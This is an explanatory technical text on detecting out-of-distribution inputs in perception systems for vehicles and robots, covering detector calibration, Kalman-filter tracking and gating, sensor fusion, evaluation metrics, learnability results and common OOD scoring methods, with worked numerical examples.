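# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs in perception systems that feed target tracking and sensor fusion

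## From sensor data to tracks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the model's training data. An input may be OOD because of its content (a horse-drawn cart on a motorway), its appearance (heavy snow) or the state of the sensor (a fogged lens). An in-distribution (ID) input resembles the training data.

Detecting out-of-distribution inputs matters in perception systems because other software acts on their output. Cars, drones, ships and radar stations use neural networks to detect objects in sensor data. A tracker links these detections over time, and a fusion stage combines them across sensors. If the network makes a confident mistake on an unfamiliar input, the mistake passes to these later stages unless something flags it.

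Most published evidence concerns road vehicles, partly because so many public recordings with several synchronised sensors come from cars. Researchers in other fields use such material too. In *UTrack* (2024), Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues at a German institute for the protection of maritime infrastructure tested a tracker on video of pedestrians, dancers and road traffic. Ships and aircraft use much the same processing chain, but the distances, clutter and objects they encounter are different, so results from the road may not hold for them.

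### One pedestrian, three sensors

A pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead of a car at dusk. The car's camera measures the light arriving from each direction, so it records colour and fine detail but not distance. The lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, and each echo gives one point in three-dimensional space. The radar sends out radio waves, whose echoes give range and angle. The shift in their frequency also gives the speed at which the pedestrian approaches or recedes, which an ordinary lidar does not measure. Cheng and Cao (2025), in *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking*, credit radar with accurate measurements in any light or weather, but its point clouds are usually too sparse to reveal much about what an object is.

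Software can still estimate distance from a single camera image, typically by assuming that the bottom edge of the box around an object touches flat ground. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the camera's pitch and height. In Cheng and Cao's set-up, a pitch error of half a degree shifted the computed position by up to 4.05 metres, and a height error of five centimetres shifted it by about 0.7 metres.

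A detector searches each frame of data for objects and outputs a detection for each one it finds. A detection consists of a box, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. For the pedestrian at dusk, the camera's detector might output a box 30 pixels wide and 85 high, the class "pedestrian" and a confidence of 0.8. A lidar detector outputs a box in metres. Traditional radar processing uses a clustering algorithm at this stage instead of a neural network. The algorithm groups neighbouring echoes and takes the centre of each group as an object's position. According to Cheng and Cao, it often merges two objects or splits one.

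All this happens many times a second. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose detector processes about 30 camera frames a second and feeds a tracker that runs at a similar rate.

### Confidence and calibration

Later stages can treat a detector's confidence as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of detections that are correct. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, gives the example of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are correct, the detector is overconfident by 0.2 at that level. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps over all confidence levels, weighted by the number of predictions at each level.

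Whether an object detector's output counts as correct depends on how closely the detected box must match the true one. Küppers measures this match by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In his tracking experiments, a detection counted as correct if this ratio was at least 0.5. A stricter threshold counts fewer detections as correct, so the same detector with the same confidences can become better or worse calibrated.

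Developers can correct a miscalibrated detector after training. In the simplest method, histogram binning, they sort detections into bins by confidence, measure the share of correct detections in each bin, and replace the confidence of each new detection with the share for its bin. This correction becomes less reliable as the data on the road diverge from the data used to compute it, and neural networks can assign high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

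Solano-Carrillo and colleagues point out that even a well-calibrated confidence describes only how reliable the class is, not how far the box may be from its true position. A tracker also needs this position uncertainty.

### The Kalman filter and the gate

A track is the tracker's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Trackers commonly maintain it with a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting where the object is and correcting that prediction with a new measurement. The size of the correction depends on two variances (expected squared errors), P for the prediction and R for the measurement.

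Suppose the filter tracks only the pedestrian's distance from the car. It predicts 20.0 metres, with a typical error of 0.3 metres, and the lidar measures 20.5 metres, with a typical error of 0.4 metres. A good lidar would have smaller errors, but these values keep the arithmetic simple.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance P | 0.3² | 0.09 m² |
| Measurement variance R | 0.4² | 0.16 m² |
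| Innovation | measurement − prediction | 0.50 m |
| Innovation variance S | P + R | 0.25 m² |
| Gain K | P / S | 0.36 |
| Updated distance | prediction + K × innovation | 20.18 m |
| Updated variance | (1 − K)P | 0.0576 m² |

The gain is the fraction of the innovation that the filter adds to its prediction, so the estimate moves 36% of the way towards the measurement. The updated variance is smaller than both P and R. It grows again before the next frame because the pedestrian may speed up or stop. If this uncertainty adds 0.0324 m², the predicted variance returns to 0.09 m² and the next update uses the same gain.

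The formulas for the gain and the updated variance don't include the measured distance, so the filter's stated uncertainty shrinks after every measurement it accepts, even a bad one. That uncertainty depends heavily on R, which rarely reflects the current frame. Solano-Carrillo and colleagues observe that trackers usually set R by a preselected rule. Küppers describes another common choice, the detector's mean squared error on a training set. Both choices reflect the detector's usual errors and don't adjust for frames in which the errors are unusual. Solano-Carrillo and colleagues propose measuring R afresh each time, using the spread of the many overlapping candidate boxes that a detector produces for an object before it selects one.

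Before updating a track, the tracker checks whether the measurement belongs to that track. It squares the innovation and divides by S, which for the pedestrian gives 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. If this ratio exceeds a limit, called the gate, the measurement stays unassigned. According to *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), the ratio for a single measured quantity approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, provided that the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the filter's variances are realistic. In that distribution, 99% of values lie below 6.63, so the pedestrian's gate extends 1.29 metres to either side of the prediction. For two measured quantities, such as position on a map, the 99% limit is 9.21.

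The percentage is a design choice. Küppers uses 95% for tracking road users, while *FusionCore* (2026), a filter that estimates a robot's own position, uses 99.9% for some of its sensors. Its limit is 10.83 for a heading and 16.27 for a three-dimensional satellite position. A 500-metre jump in the satellite signal produces a ratio of 60,505, so errors of that size are easy to reject. But a false detection one metre from the predicted position would pass the pedestrian's gate, because the gate compares only positions.

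When detections stop arriving, the filter can only predict, so P grows and the gate widens. After five empty frames the pedestrian's gate would extend 1.65 metres to either side instead of 1.29.

Gating also distorts a common check on the filter. If P and R are realistic, the squared innovation divided by S should average 1 for a single quantity, and engineers monitor that average. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the average falls below 1 for measurements that have passed a gate, even when every other assumption is met, because the gate removes large innovations. For one Gaussian quantity, a 99% gate leaves accepted innovations with about 92% of their nominal variance, and a 95% gate leaves about 76%. An engineer who looks only at accepted measurements will therefore somewhat overestimate the sensor's accuracy.

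### Starting, confirming and dropping tracks

On a busy pavement, several detections may fall inside one track's gate, and one detection may fall inside several gates. Küppers pairs tracks with detections using the Hungarian method, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019) instead updates each track with all plausible detections, weighted by their probability of belonging to it.

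A detection that fits no existing track starts a new one, which most trackers withhold at first because the detection may be a false alarm. In *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026), a tentative track becomes confirmed once it is at least half a second old and has collected five detections, and only confirmed tracks reach the output. The tracker deletes a tentative track after more than 0.2 seconds without a detection and a confirmed one after more than 0.5 seconds, which allows for brief occlusions. These rules keep a false detection in a single frame out of the output, but not one that recurs in the same place for half a second. The tracker in *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) also deletes a track that has clearly left the field of view or whose position has become too uncertain.

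A tracker that counts detections gives one with a confidence of 0.35 the same weight as one with 0.95. Some trackers instead compute an existence probability, the estimated probability that a track corresponds to a real object. *Domain-Knowledge-Aided Airborne Ground Moving Targets Tracking* (2023), a study of tracking ground vehicles from aircraft, describes a tracker that confirms a track when this probability rises above an upper bound and ends it when the probability falls below a lower bound. If a confirmed target disappears, the tracker keeps predicting its position for a set interval in case it reappears.

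Küppers derives an existence probability directly from the detector's confidence. His rule is easiest to follow in odds, where a probability of 0.8 means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Each detection multiplies the odds that the object exists by the odds of the detection's confidence, divided by the odds that an average detection from this detector is correct. This leaves out the rule's allowance for objects that appear or vanish between frames. Suppose 60% of all detections are correct, which means odds of 1.5, and the pedestrian's detections have a confidence of 0.8. Each then multiplies the odds by 4 / 1.5, or about 2.7. Three frames of these detections raise the existence probability from 0.5 to 0.73, 0.88 and then 0.95. A detection with a confidence of 0.6 would leave it unchanged, and one with a lower confidence would reduce it.

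Missed detections lower the probability that a tracked object exists. If the detector finds a real pedestrian nine times out of ten and false alarms are rare, then by Bayes' rule each miss multiplies the odds that the pedestrian exists by about 0.1. A probability of 0.95 falls to about 0.65 after one miss and 0.16 after a second consecutive miss, which is below the 0.3 at which Küppers drops a track.

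Because the confidences are multiplied together, a miscalibrated detector distorts the existence probability more with every frame. Küppers measured the effect on driving video with Faster R-CNN, a widely used camera detector. The expected calibration error of the existence probabilities was 0.174, and it fell to 0.070 when he first recalibrated the detections with a form of histogram binning that accounts for the box's position. False tracks fell from 3.06 to 1.41 per frame, but missed objects rose from 3.16 to 3.88. This trade-off is questionable for a car, and Küppers stresses the danger of missed objects. He suggests that a different confidence threshold could recover some of them.

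### Combining the sensors

The car now has up to three descriptions of the same pedestrian and needs one. In track-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and sometimes its own tracker, and a later stage combines the results. Cheng and Cao call this decision-level fusion and describe it as the traditional arrangement for radar and camera. Matching the radar's object to the camera's object requires precise knowledge of the two sensors' relative position and orientation. (Engineers also call measuring this geometry calibration, though it has nothing to do with confidence.) If one sensor has a gap, the other's detections can fill it.

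The Kalman equations can also combine the estimates from different sensors. If the lidar-based track puts the pedestrian at 20.18 metres and the radar measures 20.30 metres, both with a variance of 0.0576 m², the gain is 0.5. The fused distance is then 20.24 metres, and the variance halves to 0.0288 m². The camera contributes the class and a precise direction.

That halving is valid only if the errors of the two estimates are independent. They may not be, because two trackers that both assume steady walking will both be wrong when the pedestrian stops. Covariance intersection, a cautious alternative for errors with an unknown correlation, would leave the variance in this example at 0.0576 m², so the second sensor would not reduce the stated uncertainty.

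Feature-level fusion combines the sensors earlier, inside one neural network. The network's first layers turn the camera image and the lidar or radar points into arrays of numbers called features, often laid out on a shared grid that represents the scene from above. Later layers merge these features, and the network outputs a single box for the pedestrian with a single confidence. The network can use evidence too weak for either sensor's own detector to report, such as a faint outline in the image together with four lidar points. But because it produces no separate camera and lidar detections, a later stage cannot compare them to check whether the sensors disagree.

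### AUROC and FPR95

An OOD detection method computes a number for each input, the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. Researchers mostly report the method's quality as AUROC or FPR95, and a toy set of ten inputs can show how both metrics work.

| Inputs | OOD scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID inputs | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 |
| Five OOD inputs | 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. The five OOD and five ID inputs form 25 pairs. The OOD input at 0.35 outscores three ID inputs, the one at 0.60 outscores four, and the other three outscore all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect score would have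 an AUROC of 1.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass unflagged at the single threshold that lets 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower is better. With only five ID inputs, all five have to pass, which puts the threshold at 0.70. The OOD inputs at 0.35 and 0.60 also pass, so FPR95 is 40%. A few unusual ID inputs can change FPR95 substantially. If the highest ID score had been 0.50 instead of 0.70, FPR95 would have halved to 20%, while AUROC would have risen only to 0.92.

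FPR stands for "false positive rate", a name that makes sense only if in-distribution (ID) inputs are treated as positives. Some papers instead treat out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as positives and report the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold detects 95% of OOD inputs, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

Both measures treat each input separately. In a detector that runs at 30 frames per second, a threshold that passes 95% of ordinary frames would still flag about 1.5 ordinary frames per second, and a car could not brake for each one.

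## What counts as out of distribution

A network's training data are a sample from a probability distribution over all the images or scans it might receive. Under the strict definition, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) uses for the detection task, an input is OOD if it comes from a different distribution. This definition concerns an input's origin, and two distributions can produce the same input. For example, a grey smudge 30 pixels wide might be a distant pedestrian, of which the training data contain thousands, or a distant kangaroo, of which they contain none, and there is no way to tell which from the smudge alone. In practice, engineers use a looser definition, an input unlike the training data, and have to decide how unlike it must be and in what respect.

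### Unfamiliar objects, appearances and measurements

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of out-of-distribution input: classes absent from the training data, such as a kangaroo for a car whose training data came from cities; known objects with unusual features, such as a vehicle with a large bullbar; and changes in lighting or weather. Researchers call the appearance of new classes a semantic shift. A covariate shift changes what the inputs look like but not which class they belong to, as when a network trained on daytime images has to work at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also counts sensor faults, such as blurred cameras and vibrating sensor mountings, as covariate shifts, along with fog thicker than the designers expected.

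In a tracking system, sensor faults should be a separate category of out-of-distribution input, because a fault can affect every object in view and can remove information that training cannot recover.

| What is unfamiliar | Example | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| The object, whose class is absent from the training data | A kangaroo | Reject the class but keep the obstacle |
| The appearance or setting of a known object | A car with a large bullbar, or a car at night | Detect it correctly |
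| The measurement of a known scene | A car behind a fogged lens | Detect it while the data suffice, otherwise treat that part of the view as unobserved |

A detector whose only classes are car, cyclist and pedestrian cannot classify a kangaroo correctly. But it may still put the bounding box in the right place, and a vehicle that discarded the whole detection could hit the animal.

Researchers disagree about whether covariate shifts, which change an input's appearance but not its class, count as out of distribution (OOD). According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), some hold that a network should cope with every covariate shift and that OOD detection should look only for new classes. Others treat covariate shifts as OOD because some of them make the task ill-posed. The paper describes a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that invalidate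 the task, with no agreed boundary.

Flagging every input that looks different can make a classifier less accurate. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a set of outlier images, a common way to improve OOD detection, and its accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%. They also point out that designers build networks to ignore such changes, which makes a network's own output poorly suited to detecting them. For a car's perception system, a sensible test for flagging an input is whether it lacks the information needed to determine the answer. An object detector should find a car at night if the image shows one, but should not guess if condensation has completely obscured it.

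A single OOD score may not reveal which of the three cases has occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof about scores that give many different inputs the same value. For any such score, at least two different shifts produce exactly the same distribution of scores as ordinary inputs. This is a reason to test a score on each case separately, although the proof doesn't establish that fog and kangaroos are such a pair.

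### Errors, doubt, rarity and attacks

A detector can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and still make errors on familiar ones. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, sort objects by whether the detector should report them, whether it does, and whether the training data represent them. In their examples, a detector correctly finds a cyclist with a dog on his back, misses a person in a costume, and mistakes a common traffic cone for a pedestrian.

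Their work also shows a problem with applying image classification's definition of OOD to detectors. A classifier has a fixed list of classes, and anything else is OOD. A detector also learns from the background, meaning everything in its training frames that it should ignore. The listed classes and the background together include every possible object, so by the classifier's definition nothing would ever be OOD. Huang and colleagues therefore define OOD relative to the listed classes alone. This makes a traffic cone OOD even if the training data is full of cones. If OOD instead means unlike the training data, mistaking such a cone for a listed class is an ordinary detection error.

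Low confidence is a poor indicator that an input is unfamiliar. A detector may split its confidence between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" for someone pushing a bicycle, which is an ordinary sight. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, many images show objects of several classes. Li, Lu and colleagues found that classifiers were much less confident on these images than on other familiar ones. Measures of uncertainty separated them from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Confidence can also be high on unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 classifiers, methods based on the classifier's output had an average FPR95 above 60%, so most OOD images passed unflagged. Those results are for whole photographs, but road detectors fail in the same way. Huang and colleagues tested a lidar detector that reported a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86.

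Rare inputs can be in-distribution. If one training image in 100,000 shows a horse-drawn cart, and carts appear on the road at the same rate, the distribution has not shifted, though the detector may handle carts badly because it was trained on so few examples.

Low probability density is also a poor definition, because density depends on how the input is measured. Suppose object distances in the training data are uniform between 1 and 100 metres, so the density is the same at 2 metres as at 50. A stereo camera measures disparity, which is proportional to 1 divided by the distance, and the density of disparity is (50/2)² = 625 times higher for an object at 50 metres than for one at 2 metres. A rule that flags low density in disparity would therefore flag the nearest objects first.

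Li, Lu and colleagues argue that what matters is how much likelier an input is under the other distribution than under the training distribution. That ratio doesn't depend on the units, but computing it requires knowing the other distribution. In their example, ID values follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD values one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using a perfect model of the ID density to detect OOD values means treating values far from 0 in either direction as suspicious, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating only large values as suspicious gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the OOD values lie.

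Deliberate alteration is a separate category because it depends on someone's intention. An attacker can make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice, and by most measures the altered image remains close to the training data. Someone can also smear mud on a lens deliberately, but the image looks the same as if the mud had come off the road.

### From pixels to sequences

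Whether an input is OOD also depends on the unit being examined. *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving* (Hammam, 2026) evaluates camera networks on individual pixels and, separately, on whole objects. These two evaluations can give very different impressions of the same network. A kangaroo in a box of 60 by 90 pixels covers at most 5,400 of the roughly 2.07 million pixels in a high-definition frame. A threshold that passes 95% of ordinary pixels still flags about 103,000 of them, or about 19 times the area of the box. Even if the threshold also flags every pixel of the kangaroo, the animal may be only one of many flagged regions.

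Huang and colleagues instead score each detection, using only the network's features at that detection's location, since features from the whole scan would mix in other objects. An object that the detector misses gets no score. Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per detection or per frame. If a frame contains 20 familiar objects and each independently has a 95% chance of passing the threshold, 64% of such frames will contain at least one false flag (1 − 0.95²⁰).

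A frame can be unfamiliar even if every object in it is familiar, as when ordinary cars stand sideways across a motorway. Hammam counts such unseen scene configurations as OOD. It makes sense to judge a lasting fault at the level of the sensor, because a dirty lens affects every frame until someone cleans it. Evidence of the fault can then build up over many frames and objects, whereas an unfamiliar object such as a kangaroo may be in view for only a second or two.

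Some faults show up only across a sequence of inputs. A frozen camera keeps delivering the same ordinary image, so detecting the fault requires comparing successive frames. Hodge and colleagues cite a method that makes predictions on sliding windows of data and combines the results in one statistical test, but they note that most techniques in their review ignore time.

### Four hard cases

A familiar car in fog is OOD only if the training data lack comparable fog. As the fog thickens, the problem gradually shifts from unfamiliar appearance to degraded measurement, at different fog densities for different sensors. The camera may no longer detect the car while the radar still measures it normally. The system should then rely on the radar and treat the camera's view as unobserved for that frame.

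An animal described as absent from the training set is often absent only from the labels. If kangaroos appear unlabelled in the training frames, the detector learns to treat them as background. They are then in distribution, so even a perfect OOD detector would not flag them.

A person printed on a billboard may look just like a real pedestrian within the camera detector's bounding box. An OOD score computed from those pixels should therefore be low, and the detection is an error on a familiar-looking input. The evidence that the pedestrian isn't real is outside the box, in the billboard's edges, or in lidar points that form a flat panel. However, in one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a lidar detector itself reported a signboard as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74.

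A lidar with one dead sector may produce fewer points, none of them unusual. The detector works normally on objects elsewhere and has nothing to score in the dead sector. The input is OOD only at the level of the scan or the sensor, and even there an empty sector may just be open sky. The tracker treats each missing detection as evidence that the object has gone, and may drop the track of a real pedestrian after two empty frames. If the system detects the fault, it can treat the sector as unobserved, so that missing detections there give no information about whether an object is present.

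### Whether OOD detection is learnable

Since the training data contain no OOD inputs, it is not obvious that any method can learn to recognise them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) formalise this question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* An algorithm receives labelled examples from K known classes. At test time, an unknown fraction α of the inputs is OOD, meaning they belong to none of these classes. The algorithm must classify the ID inputs and assign all others to one extra class. Its risk is its average loss over this mixture of ID and OOD inputs.

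The designer doesn't know which ID and OOD distributions will occur, only a set of possible pairs. OOD detection is learnable for that set if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk its family of models can achieve. A single rate of improvement must hold for every pair.

Overlap between the two distributions makes this impossible. Suppose there is one known class, 10% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs are indistinguishable grey smudges, and everything else is easy to separate. A model that flags smudges has a risk of 0.1 × (1 − α), and a model that accepts them has a risk of 0.2 × α. If α is 0.1, accepting is better (0.02 against 0.09). If α is 0.5, flagging is better (0.05 against 0.10). The training data are the same in both situations, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing correctly in both.

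Fang and colleagues turn this into a general condition. If R(α) is the lowest achievable risk, learning requires that

R(α) = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out,

where R_in and R_out are the lowest achievable risks on ID and OOD inputs taken separately. In the smudge example both are zero, because one model can accept everything and another can flag everything. The right-hand side is therefore zero, but R(0.1) is 0.02. It follows that no algorithm succeeds for all possible pairs of distributions, unless its family of models offers only one way to divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

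Fang and colleagues also prove that learning is impossible for the set of all non-overlapping pairs if the models have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures flexibility as the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification. The theorem also assumes that, for any given input, some model can flag it, and that the models can accept infinitely many inputs. Intuitively, a finite sample leaves gaps between the training examples, and OOD inputs may lie in those gaps. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so the difficulty does not come from having to choose a threshold.

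Several restrictions make learning possible again:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** For non-overlapping distributions, a large enough network then suffices. Digital sensors formally meet this condition, but the number of possible high-definition colour images has about 15 million digits, so the guarantee is little help in deciding how much data to collect.
- **Finitely many ID distributions.** Learning is then possible, for bounded inputs, exactly when each ID distribution has a model that is close to the best possible both at classifying its inputs and at flagging every OOD distribution that may accompany it.
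- **Bounded densities.** It is enough that the combined density of ID and OOD inputs stays between fixed limits over a finite region, that some model makes no errors, and that the family of models is not too flexible.
- **A minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs.** With suitable models and a bounded input space, detection is learnable. Fang and colleagues leave open what is possible when OOD inputs closely resemble ID ones.

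Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, take a less pessimistic view by letting the required amount of training data depend on the distributions, rather than requiring one amount that suffices for all of them. Even then, OOD detection is not always learnable when the in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It is learnable when a known minimum distance separates the two. The algorithm accepts any input within that distance of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the in-distribution region. Detection is also learnable without a minimum distance if the probability densities are smooth enough.

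These conditions suit some cases better than others. A minimum distance between cars and kangaroos is plausible, at least at close range. Fog can thicken gradually, so no minimum distance separates clear views from foggy ones. The pedestrian on the billboard may be indistinguishable from a real one in the camera image.

A network's features can also overlap when the images themselves are distinct. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily because its training had not required it to tell them apart. A distance measure on those features flagged dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

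### Restricting the operating domain

An engineer may reply that a car doesn't have to cope with every possible distribution. Its makers can declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which they claim the system is safe, such as motorways in daylight with rain below a stated rate. This is partly right, because the impossibility results depend on a very large set of possible distributions, and a declared domain makes that set smaller. Some of the domain's limits are also easy to check without a neural network, since a map gives the type of road and a clock gives the time of day.

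But the domain and the training data have different limits. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may include too few examples for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of the settings its developers chose for training. Restricting the domain helps with the Chinese sign but not with signs inside the domain that the network failed to learn.

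Declaring a domain does not keep the car inside it either. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. The system has to recognise when it has left its domain, and they assign that job to OOD detection. Relying on the declared domain therefore means relying partly on OOD detection, the capability that was in doubt.

Restricting a system's operating domain excludes bad weather more easily than sensor faults or stray objects. A lidar can lose a sector on a dry motorway at noon, and an animal can cross a road that meets every condition of the domain. A fully autonomous car that must drive anywhere has no such restriction.

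Hodge and colleagues recommend that the specification set a numerical target for the OOD detector, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate. Because no detector works for every possible distribution, this target means little unless the specification also lists the objects, appearances and sensor faults that the test must include.

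## Scores that flag unfamiliar inputs

The simplest OOD score is based on the network's confidence. Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives since 2017, largely because that confidence is often high on unfamiliar inputs. Most were designed for classifiers, which assign one class to a whole image or a cropped object, and need some adaptation to work with object detectors.

### How a classifier becomes confident far from its data

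The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, from the features of the layer before it. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into confidences:

p_c = exp(f_c) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

The confidences always add up to 1. A classifier with the classes car, cyclist and pedestrian therefore cannot indicate "none of these", and it divides its full confidence among the three even when the input is a deer.

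Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. If one image produces the logits (6, 0, 0) and another produces (10, 4, 4), both give the first class a confidence of 0.995, because adding 4 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, or log-sum-exp, is about 6.0 for the first image and 10.0 for the second. If familiar images usually produce log-sum-exp values near 10, the first image is suspicious, but its confidence doesn't distinguish it from the second.

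For a large class of networks, confidence approaches 1 as inputs move away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from linear operations, such as convolutions, and the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

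Multiplying an input by a growing factor α eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and there are only finitely many. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the gap between the leading logit and the others widens without limit, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. With two classes whose logits are 0.5α and 0.3α, for example, the confidence in the leading class is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50.

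The proof covers almost every starting input and needs only a mild condition, that no two classes have identical linear parts in the same region. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to soften confidence, only makes the effect appear at a larger α. Log-sum-exp doesn't help in this example either, because it grows roughly as 0.5α and would make the input look more and more familiar. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points, instead gives all classes nearly equal confidence far from the data.

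The theorem relies on scaling an input indefinitely, so it doesn't strictly apply to images, whose pixels have a maximum value. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues searched for the smallest factor by which they could scale up images of random noise to make a classifier 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, 99.9% of them still received a confidence above 95%.

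The theorem doesn't apply to an animal on the road, which is much closer to the training images than this noise is. High confidence in that case is more likely to come from overlapping features, as with the dogs and cats described earlier. The same CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, which contains other classes, compared with 0.95 on the CIFAR-10 test images.

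### The main families of scores

In the formulas below, z is the list of features from the layer before the logits, and a higher score means a less familiar input.

| Family | OOD score | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max p_c | None |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(f_c) | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | min over classes of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) | One matrix multiplication and a comparison with each class |
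| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance from z to the k-th closest training example | A search through stored features |
| Ensemble disagreement | Entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions | One full pass for each network |
| Training with outliers | Any of the above, after different training | None beyond the chosen score |

Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced maximum softmax probability as an OOD score in 2017, and it is still the standard baseline. It typically fails by treating difficult inputs as unfamiliar. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured this on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different methods. The score's average AUROC for separating familiar images from OOD images was 0.907 when the familiar images had been classified correctly, but only 0.677 when they had been misclassified. Nearest-neighbour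 distance was much less sensitive to such errors, with AUROCs of 0.891 and 0.840 respectively.

Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020. It is log-sum-exp with the sign reversed, so it would distinguish the two images that each had a confidence of 0.995. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) shows that log-sum-exp equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the largest confidence. Competition between classes therefore affects the two scores in opposite ways. For example, someone pushing a bicycle might produce the logits (0, 6, 6). The largest confidence is 0.50, so the softmax score flags the input as doubtful. Log-sum-exp is 6.7, slightly higher than for the clear-cut logits (6, 0, 0), so the energy score rates the input as slightly more familiar.

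The energy score depends on unfamiliar inputs producing low logits, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this because the usual loss depends only on the softmax confidences and doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits. This may be why results differ so much between networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* reports that softmax had the lowest FPR95 on ResNet-50d and energy had the lowest on MobileNetV3. In one test by Li, Lu and colleagues, the scores were almost equal on ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 77.4% for softmax and 77.8% for energy. On the largest network in that test, a vision transformer, energy was clearly better, at 46.9% compared with 56.2% for softmax, but it still accepted nearly half of the OOD images.

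### Distances between features

Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis score in 2018. After training, an engineer runs the training data through the network and records the mean features μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those means. The score of a new input is the squared distance from its features to the nearest class mean, measured relative to that variation. This score is the many-dimensional version of the ratio that a tracker compares with its gate.

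Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An input 3 units from the mean in the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while an input 3 units from the mean in the second has a squared distance of 36, because training examples are rarely that far from the mean in the second feature.

The method assumes that every class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. According to *CORE* (2026), it typically fails through covariance collapse when there are many features. Some directions then have almost no measured variance, and dividing by that variance can turn a negligible deviation into a huge distance.

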